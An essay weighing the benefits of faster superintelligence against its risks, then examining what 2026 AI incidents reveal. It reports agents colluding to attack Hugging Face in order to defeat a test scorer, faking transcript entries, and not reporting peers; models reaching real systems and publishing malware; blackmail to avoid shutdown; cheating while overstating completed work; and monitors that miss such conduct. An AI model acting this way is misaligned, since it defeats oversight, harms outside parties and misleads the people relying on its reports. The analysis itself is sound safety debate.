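People would keep dying while superintelligence was delayed, even if the delay made it much safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die unless medicine changes radically. He thinks a superintelligence could bring about that change by curing diseases and reversing ageing. On this view, choosing to remain without superintelligence is also a risk.

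Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to surgery, while other writers, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, have compared it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for nothing. Bostrom's patient has severe heart disease and can expect to live several more months, with the daily risk of a fatal attack slowly rising. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it will bring many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may make sense, though the patient could die first.

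Refusing the operation is also dangerous, but the comparison makes the choice look more urgent and better understood than it is. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at about 40 years, so most of these patients could wait quite a while for a better surgeon. Surgeons can also estimate the odds from many earlier bypasses, whereas nobody has ever built a superintelligence or knows that it would cure the disease. A heart patient also consents to the operation and risks only their own life.

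### How far opponents of delay would go

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to develop AGI quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully, during which time researchers could study the actual system. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström nonetheless calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist. He has a point about the stage before AGI, since in many of Bostrom's scenarios people now alive would do best if companies reached AGI sooner than they otherwise would. But if OpenAI's Brockman was right that Astra could count as AGI, that stage may already be over, and Bostrom's advice would now favour slowing down.

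The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen allows no such exception. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder". That word doesn't help his case, because if blocking a cure is murder, it is hard to see why a company that knowingly took a 5 percent chance of killing everyone should be judged less harshly.

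Matthew Barnett works at Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, so he has a commercial interest in rapid progress. But he would accept a delay if it reduced the risk of extinction enough. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile for a cut of one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die.

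At today's rate, the number of deaths over ten years is closer to 620 million. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, so Barnett's conclusion still holds with the corrected figure, provided that AI would have prevented those deaths. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, uses almost the same trade-off between delay and extinction risk when he considers only people now alive. They disagree mainly about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would hardly change the odds.

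He reasons that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and improved the next version, and that a pause would interrupt this process. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, this argument is much weaker for a failure that might leave nobody to learn from it. Barnett also relied on current models behaving well in the vast majority of conversations, and he wrote in January, six months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

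He also argues that most stories of extinction assume an AI with extraordinary technical powers, and that such an AI could do just as much good. The molecular machines that Yudkowsky fears, for example, might cure ageing. That may be true, but the good would probably take longer. Someone could release a deadly virus without testing it, whereas a treatment for ageing has to be safe in humans and then reach billions of them.

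### From deaths per year to deaths caused by delay

The figure of 62 million includes everyone who dies in a year. The number who would die because of a one-year delay depends on how many deaths a superintelligence would prevent, and how soon.

As an invented example, suppose a superintelligence would eventually prevent 50 million deaths a year, but its treatments would take 20 years to reach everyone. The number of deaths prevented would rise by 2.5 million each year until it reached 50 million. If the superintelligence arrived a year late, 2.5 million more people would die in each of those 20 years. That adds up to 50 million additional deaths, the same as if the treatments had reached everyone immediately.

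Slow trials and scarce factories therefore change whom a delay harms, but the harm is still large. In the first year, 2.5 million people die because of the delay, and most of the people it eventually harms are not yet ill. Many of the people who are dying now would die even if superintelligence arrived on time.

The total would be smaller if people used the extra year to prepare for a faster rollout. In the example, shortening the rollout from 20 years to 18 would save as many lives as were lost to the delay. This favours delay only if hospitals, regulators and manufacturers would have prepared less well without it. The total would also be smaller if something other than AI determined when treatments became available. If a treatment has to wait for a factory that will open in 2045, it makes no difference whether an AI designs the treatment in 2035 or 2036, unless a better AI could also have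 built the factory sooner.

Many of the 50 million die of malaria, tuberculosis and other diseases that doctors can already prevent or treat. They need money and clinics more than new discoveries. Curing one disease may also postpone death only briefly, since someone who survives cancer at 85 may die of heart failure at 88. The 50 million deaths count fully against delay only if AI also stops people from ageing. Bostrom assumes that it would, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If AI could cure individual diseases but not ageing, a year's delay would lose far fewer years of life. And nobody benefits if the superintelligence kills everyone, so the whole benefit should be multiplied by the chance that things go well.

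Bostrom doubts that AI slightly weaker than AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach the whole world. Yet his models assume that death rates fall as soon as someone successfully launches a superintelligence. A superintelligence might shorten the trials and build the factories, but he doesn't estimate how much time this would save. The omission matters most for the very old, who in his account have the most to lose from waiting. If the rollout took 20 years, few of them would live to benefit from even a prompt launch.

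### How much AI has sped up medicine

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. The developer of one earlier candidate dropped it during phase 1 trials, and another candidate failed in phase 2.

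The lack of approvals is weak evidence against the newest models, which have not had time to produce a finished drug. According to the FDA's description, which the tracker reproduces, the first phase of clinical trials takes several months, the second up to two years and the third one to four years, all before the agency begins its review. Even if an AI designed a perfect drug today, ordinary patients would probably not get it until the 2030s.

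Amodei is more hopeful. His 2024 essay on the benefits of AI centres on a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade, as Häggström recounts, and in an interview he suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he has confused a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. She notes that only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised that to 100 percent, the same number of candidates would yield ten times as many medicines, but doctors would still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait for the results.

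Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests on rats predict the human response to osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 83.7 percent of the drugs' final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases. But better predictions have not been enough to make companies rush to develop these drugs, and only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare even among people with weak bones, so a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, to show that its drug prevents them.

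Ageing is an even harder case, since a trial measuring lifespan might last for decades. Doctors could avoid the wait with a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as a blood marker, that reliably predicts the outcome. Regulators accept such signs in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half for solid tumours. In a 2015 study that Teslo cites, blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, which the researchers attributed to shorter trials. AI could help find new surrogates, but qualifying bone density as one for osteoporosis took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, not a shortage of scientific ability.

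Rules can change quickly in an emergency. Companies developed and tested the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year, without advanced AI. Governments paid for doses in advance, and so many people were catching the virus that trials produced results quickly. A superintelligence might persuade governments to treat ageing with similar urgency, but it could not make people age faster to shorten a trial. It would have to find a surrogate measure, or predict a drug's effects on the body so well that regulators trusted the prediction.

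### Poverty and slower growth

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that technology is the only unlimited source of growth. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2 percent of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest. Growth has lifted billions of people out of poverty over the past two centuries, so the claim that it benefits people broadly has much better support than any forecast about ageing.

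The loss from a delay could be large because growth compounds. If superintelligence would raise the world's annual growth from 3 percent to 10 percent, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 6 percent lower in each later year while the faster growth lasted. That is a serious loss for someone who can barely afford food. But the 10 percent is only an illustration, and no economy has yet had a superintelligence whose effect could be measured.

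People could also keep using today's models during a delay. Companies are still learning what to do with them, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, much of the growth from existing AI is still to come. Their view would make postponement less necessary, but it would also mean that less would be lost by waiting.

It is also uncertain who would receive the gains, including the medical benefits. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. If everyone else had the usual 40 years left, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. That is an extreme case, and the price of a treatment usually falls over time. But Bostrom's average assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a few people could afford it, delay would cause far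 fewer deaths.

### Other dangers in the meantime

During a delay, people also remain exposed to wars, pandemics and other disasters that superintelligence might have helped prevent. Bostrom suggests that a well-aligned system could warn leaders about the likely results of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. He expects the danger from other technologies to grow. If Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 percent a year for existential risks other than AI is about right, a 20-year wait would carry a risk of about 2 percent. People now alive would also be at risk from smaller disasters, such as a nuclear war that could kill hundreds of millions without ending humanity.

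A pause would also prolong the misuse of existing AI by delaying better defences against it. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to build bioweapons or by provoking a major war. If so, a long pause at that level would be dangerous.

This argument against delay has the weakest support. A superintelligence that worked as intended could reduce many dangers, but the race to build one could provoke a war, and the models that companies built along the way would help attackers as well as defenders. One critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why we should expect more advanced AI to reduce these risks more than it added to them. The answer probably depends on the danger. Better AI might find software flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, but even if an AI designed a vaccine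 quickly, making and distributing it after an attack had begun would still take time.

### Whether specialised tools could bring most of the benefits

Many supporters of postponement argue that medicine can progress without superintelligence. Aguirre would still allow specialised tools, as would Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. In the comments on Barnett's essay, Guy Raveh argued that most of AI's contributions to science had come from AI systems for biology, such as AlphaFold, while language models had caused most of the problems. If so, developers could speed up work on the biology systems while slowing down language models. A commenter on *the costs of caution* similarly saw no conflict between being careful with language models and making medical progress now.

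AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million. It can't write software or carry out a plan, so people don't worry that it will seize power. But knowing a protein's shape helps mainly in the early stages of finding a drug. Researchers still have to find out whether blocking the protein will cure anyone and whether the drug will damage the liver.

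Barnett answered Raveh that AlphaFold would do far less for human health than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had already explained why in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, arguing that extending lives past 120 would take new technologies, such as tiny machines that repair cells or ways to regrow whole tissues, and that today's economy is too small to produce them.

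Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research. The scanner needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers, which all came from other industries. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it had little practical use until the 1940s, when wartime engineers learned to produce it in bulk with skills they had gained from making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. Barnett and colleagues conclude that medicine needs a huge AI workforce to build the industries that future treatments will depend on.

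These examples show that a cure can depend on progress far outside medicine, but not that it depends on superintelligence, since people built the helium plants and penicillin factories without it. AI might speed up such progress, which matters a great deal to anyone now over 50. But if new industries have to come first, the benefits would arrive long after superintelligence did, and it would be misleading to suggest that building it is all that's needed to save patients who are dying this year.

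Teslo and Barnett agree that designing better drugs is not enough, but they propose very different remedies. Teslo mainly wants better surrogate endpoints and quicker permission for early trials, as in Australia, where most such trials can begin after getting an ethics committee's approval and notifying the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States. Governments could adopt these reforms during a postponement of any length.

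Barnett's deeper objection is that nobody can separate the usefulness of general agents from their danger, because both come from the ability to do almost any job. That may be true at the extremes, but there is a wide range between AlphaFold and a superintelligence, which includes today's agents and the better ones that pacing would allow. Specialised systems can also be dangerous. A contributor to the discussion of *the costs of caution* warned that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would threaten civilisation. A strong enough tool for designing medicines might even violate the Sanders and Casar bill's rule on biological weapons.

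Bostrom accepts that a treatment for ageing developed without AGI would change his conclusions. Suppose people became confident that within five years medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent. Someone who waited 50 years for superintelligence would then face roughly today's risk of death for five years and about a tenth of it for the other 45, which adds up to less than ten years' worth of risk at today's rate. A critic in the discussion of his paper complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although so much depends on it. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

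### How to find out what depends on superintelligence

Researchers could start by recording how long each stage of development takes. Suppose a new medicine takes 12 years: five to find and seven to test, approve and manufacture. An AI that found the drug instantly would cut the total to seven years, and greater skill at finding drugs could not cut it further. If those seven years shrank with each generation of AI, because agents recruited patients faster or ran better factories, a superintelligence might well shrink them further. But if they shrank only when regulators changed the rules, governments could get most of the gain without superintelligence.

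Laboratories could also give different tools to teams working on the same diseases. Some teams would get only specialised systems, others would also get today's general agents, and a later group would use the next generation. The laboratories would then compare how many of each group's drugs worked in patients, rather than how many promising molecules each group produced. A large improvement with each generation would mean that holding back the next one leads to preventable deaths. Zasocitinib's approval, by contrast, would be almost no evidence about superintelligence, because its developers did not use one.

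For ageing, the most informative results would be a treatment that greatly extended the lives of old animals and an early marker that reliably predicted how long people would live. With both, a human trial might take years instead of decades. If researchers got that far using specialised tools, the medical case for hurrying would be much weaker. But if those tools kept producing better drugs for single diseases while people still died at about the same ages, Barnett and colleagues would have a stronger case that the larger benefits require more capable AI.

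## Whether today's failures foretell a superintelligence's behaviour

How much risk is worth taking for better medicine depends on how dangerous a superintelligence would be. None exists, so researchers can study only today's systems, and people disagree about how much anyone can learn from them.

Some people think present failures are early forms of the problem they fear from superintelligence. In their view, an agent that breaks into another company's computers to pass a test has the same fault as a superintelligence that takes over. Training has left both with an aim that nobody chose, and both pursue it past the limits people set. If they are right, similar failures should keep appearing as models improve, doing more damage and becoming harder to spot, even if developers fix each case they find.

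Others see today's failures as the ordinary faults of a new technology. If they are right, engineers should be able to trace each failure to a cause, such as a badly designed test. Failures should also become rarer with each generation of models, including in situations that developers never trained for.

A superintelligence might also differ so much from current AI that today's record, good or bad, is nearly irrelevant. No result from current systems can refute this view, because it implies no particular trend in them. Someone who holds it could dismiss the danger as speculation or distrust every reassuring test, but couldn't consistently cite the Hugging Face break-in as proof of danger or polite chatbots as proof of safety.

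### Inside the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program on its own, using one specified flaw. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

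Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. Agents that were stuck looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had got the answers. Most of their later work, including the attack, was aimed at getting round that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

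OpenAI and early news reports said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents' more important motive was to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Most therefore had both motives, but the scorer was the main one for about 60 percent. The difference matters because an agent that learns how its examiner detects cheating could use that knowledge on any task, whereas looking up an answer helps it cheat on only one.

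In the same classification, 66 of the 100 had a broader interest in gaining access to computers or credentials. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) calls this power-seeking. The label fits the argument that access and resources help with almost any goal, but the agents mostly wanted these things to pass a test.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but most joined anyway. More than 90 percent of those active on the message board while the attack was growing took part. One agent reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking. Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had proposed the email then dropped the plan.

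No agent warned a person, though the investigators found three to six that briefly considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. This is discouraging for developers who hope that AI systems will report one another's misconduct.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to unapproved channels. If so, training the models in a useful skill also taught them to collude.

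### What the investigation left open

The agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions that matter most for predicting what a superintelligence would do: how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

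The investigators had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have caught any.

This uncertainty matters most for deception. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring software, though a faked record could also mislead a human reader. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide anything from people, but their search relied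 on the agents' written reasoning and on another AI's reading of it.

OpenAI's report supplies some of the missing evidence about training. The company reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating became more common as they went on. One agent, told to rebuild a program it couldn't see, found a way to copy the hidden original, and training rewarded it for the result. During one run, agents also became more likely to probe systems outside their task. This is some of the best evidence that present failures are early forms of a larger problem, because the training that made the model more capable also made it more likely to misbehave.

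OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise systems on the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software ChatGPT ordinarily uses. That supports the view that the fault is ordinary and fixable. But a small rate can matter when there are many agents. If one agent in ten broke out of its test environment (an invented figure), a hundredfold improvement would reduce the rate to one in a thousand, and 30,000 agents would still produce about 30 break-outs.

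### Recklessness without concealment at Anthropic

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined four incidents involving its own models. All four happened during hacking tests in which Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Each model worked alone. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

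In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since withdrawn that explanation.

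To test how reliable the statements were, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the earlier work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless about harm and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

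Two other models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, though it kept attacking in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, coordinated and tried to falsify their records. But in both companies' incidents, models kept going after they had good reason to stop. That is far from a plan to take over, but it is close to the persistence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

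In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. We would expect an improvement that large from an ordinary fault, although 30 percent is still a lot. The later models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so the result may not carry over to the real internet. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, though it has evidence that more alignment training reduces it.

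Two other results are less reassuring. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. One of its new monitoring systems, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the attack, but Anthropic runs these tests without such filters to measure what a model can do.

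Other companies have had similar trouble. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Cheating in everyday work

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had described a milder problem in April, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long and difficult tasks, they often skipped the hard parts, claimed to have finished and played down problems. On very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making clear that they had. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all its instructions, it would typically admit that it hadn't. The AI reviewers he used were much more likely to miss cheating if he didn't tell them to look for it.

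This is one expert's experience, not a measured study. He says the way he works probably makes such failures more common. He suspects training on hard-to-grade work rewards the models for appearing to succeed, and he doesn't think they have coherent bad goals or mean to sabotage anything. He gave about a 70 percent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45 percent chance that it would virtually disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about whether the work is good.

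If a company uses an AI for alignment research, such as working out how to make the next model safe, an AI that has learned to produce convincing answers could mislead the people relying on it, even if it has no goal of harming them. Present failures might then matter more because they cause mistakes in building a superintelligence than because they show how one would behave.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

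Developers can test a model in only some of the situations it will meet, so they need improvements in those situations to extend to the rest. Blackmail is a good test case. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, Clauday's summary of the work, reports that training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22 percent to 15 percent, and adding ethical reasoning to the same responses cut it to 3 percent. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test. In the advice, a person faced the dilemma and the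 AI only offered guidance, so the improvement carried over to a quite different situation. By contrast, training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the score could wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a developer's statement of how its AI should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. The added step substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents, which makes it a useful tool for developers. The researchers also found that two models given identical alignment training, with the same examples of good behaviour, could adopt different values depending on which statement the earlier documents had discussed.

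OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a related method. After researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, it behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents. This effect tended to disappear once they trained the model to reason. Using documents about aligned rather than misaligned AI made little difference on more realistic tests of conversation and agent work.

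The OpenAI result doesn't refute Anthropic's, because the two came from different methods and models. But if alignment training carries over in some cases and not in others, and nobody can predict which, then a falling failure rate in today's tests is weak evidence of how a system far outside the range of those tests would behave.

### Consistent aims or a hot mess

The classic fear is of an AI that pursues the wrong goal consistently. A very capable AI might instead fail erratically, like a person whose life is a "hot mess". Anthropic tried to measure which kind of failure is more common, using models from the summer of 2025 that included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The researchers divided a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt at a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They then calculated

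incoherence = error from variance ÷ total error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and the researchers add up squared errors. A model that always answers 14 has an incoherence of 0, because it makes the same error every time. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also misses by 4 on every attempt, but its average answer is 10, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

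The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, calls this relationship extremely robust. The effect of intelligence was less clear, since more intelligent models made more incoherent errors in two of three experimental settings but had mixed results in the third. If longer reasoning and action also make the errors of much stronger systems more incoherent, their failures on long tasks would look more like accidents than the results of a plan.

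*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this technical meaning of incoherence is not the ordinary one. A chess player's blunders vary from game to game, for example, even though the player is trying to win every time, so measuring how much the blunders vary doesn't reveal whether the player has a constant aim. Harder tasks may also require more reasoning and lead to more scattered guesses, in which case the extra reasoning wouldn't be what made the errors incoherent.

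The Hugging Face agents misread evidence, interfered with one another and joined the attack for various reasons. As a group, they still broke into a well-defended company within days, so erratic agents can do organised harm.

### Before and after

Supporters of a long postponement can accept all these results and still object that none of them comes from a system that could take over. Developers can test safety methods only on systems too weak to do so, because testing a stronger one would put everyone at risk. The methods then have to work the first time they are used on a system that could take over. That system would be the first to have the opportunity, so deceptive alignment might go unnoticed until then.

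*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI typically expect monitoring to fail eventually, when humans can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if somebody points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. Different methods would probably fail at about the same time, so a developer using several might lose them all, possibly before AI became broadly superhuman.

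One reply is that AI improves gradually, so with each new model developers face a slightly harder version of a problem they have already met, and they can correct their methods as they go. They have already made progress on some faults, such as blackmail and reckless hacking, which have become less common. There may also be a long period in which AI systems can steal money or damage a company but can't defeat humanity, and developers could learn from failures in that period whether their methods were still working.

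But gradual progress in ability can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. A prisoner who grows a little stronger each day has no reason to try the door until he can break it down, so his good conduct before then proves little. Developers have also fixed only the faults they could see. And warnings help only if people act on them. On 27 June, during an earlier run of ExploitGym, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. If AI research speeds up, people will have less time to react, which is why supporters of pacing cite these incidents.

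Even if the first dangerous system were just another generation, we would have only a short record to judge it by. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace, a method that has worked *n* times in a row has a 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of failing next time, if we know nothing else about it. After eight successful generations, that chance is still 10 percent.

A good test record is less informative if the model might be deceiving its testers. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or to be hiding a bad goal, and that a sound model would pass all its tests 99 percent of the time and a deceptive one 90 percent. Passing them all raises the chance that the model is sound only from 50 percent to 52 percent, while failing any of them lowers it to 9 percent. So it can be reasonable to give failures more weight than successes.

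An AI that was patiently hiding a bad goal would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face over a test score. An attack that open and reckless is better evidence that training rewards cheating than that models are already waiting for a chance to take over.

The before-and-after argument therefore shows that some risk will remain untested, but not how large that risk is. Someone who expects many intermediate systems and careful developers can accept the argument and still think the risk is small.

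In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He uses this rough figure to express how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

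He is right that governments can't wait for everyone to agree. But uncertainty alone doesn't lead to an estimate of 50 percent, since someone equally unsure might say 5 or 90. A pause would give researchers time to settle the disputes if research on weaker systems could do so, but it wouldn't help if only a superintelligence's behaviour could settle them.

### A sceptical case, one year on

In November 2025, El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued instead that the evidence should make people doubt that a catastrophe is near. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Sixty years later, El Louadi wrote, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, AI with strategic awareness of its own, or lethal misalignment that developers couldn't correct.

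For most of those sixty years, though, no computer could write a useful program unaided, so the fact that none redesigned itself tells us almost nothing. Only the last few years count as a test, and events in 2026 have overtaken several of El Louadi's claims about them:

- El Louadi described current models as narrow, a label that no longer fits today's agents.
- The paper reported smooth progress, with no sign that AI was speeding up its own development. METR's November 2026 estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is such a sign.
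- El Louadi wrote that rates of catastrophic failure had fallen by orders of magnitude year after year. In 2026, OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training, and Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models that Anthropic tested to attack outsiders or leave its test environment.

Another of El Louadi's arguments was weak even in 2025. Yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending soared, and El Louadi took this as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

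The central observation, that people who predict extinction are predicting something nobody has seen, has held up better. Anthropic said in June that fully automated self-improvement had not happened, and none of the incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic involved a lasting hostile goal or a fault that developers had shown to be uncorrectable.

### Which present harms are informative

It is useful to ask of any present harm whether the same fault would become more dangerous in a more capable system. Bias mostly would not. El Louadi seems right to attribute it to human imperfections that models inherit from their training data. If Workday's screening software is biased, as Derek Mobley alleges, it has no aim that it would defend against an auditor. A more capable version might reject the wrong applicants more efficiently, but it wouldn't try to stop anyone from correcting it.

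Deliberate misuse shows how much harm people can do with AI, but it is weak evidence of what an AI would do unprompted. Still, the hackers who told Claude a false story about defensive testing showed how a false belief can lead a model to act against its training. Mythos 5 is more worrying in this respect because it maintained a false story of its own despite plainly visible evidence against it.

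Chatbots that harm their users are some evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so good behaviour that developers see in short tests may not last. Flattery is also evidence, because a model that tells people what they want to hear is putting approval ahead of the truth. Greenblatt suspects a similar cause when models exaggerate how much work they have done. This weakens El Louadi's view that flattery is reassuring because it looks like deference.

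Cases where agents evade limits are the most informative, because they show directly what a model does when a rule blocks its goal. The same behaviour would be more dangerous in a more capable system. But the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins all happened during hacking tests, with the usual safeguards off. In both companies' experiments, changes to the models or their instructions also made such behaviour much less common.

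### Observations that should change minds

People who see today's failures as early forms of a catastrophe should worry less if several successive generations of models stop at the first credible sign of real harm in situations unlike any in their training. They should also worry less if an agent that finds others breaking the rules tells a person without being prompted. Neither behaviour would be likely if training were steadily strengthening a drive to finish the task whatever the consequences.

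People who see today's failures as ordinary faults should become more worried if agents carry out an attack on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in while doing routine work for customers, with the normal safeguards on. An agent that kept pursuing an aim after its task had ended would be further evidence against their view, as would sustained, well-planned attempts to hide from people. So would a more capable model that took harmful actions more often than its predecessor despite more alignment training.

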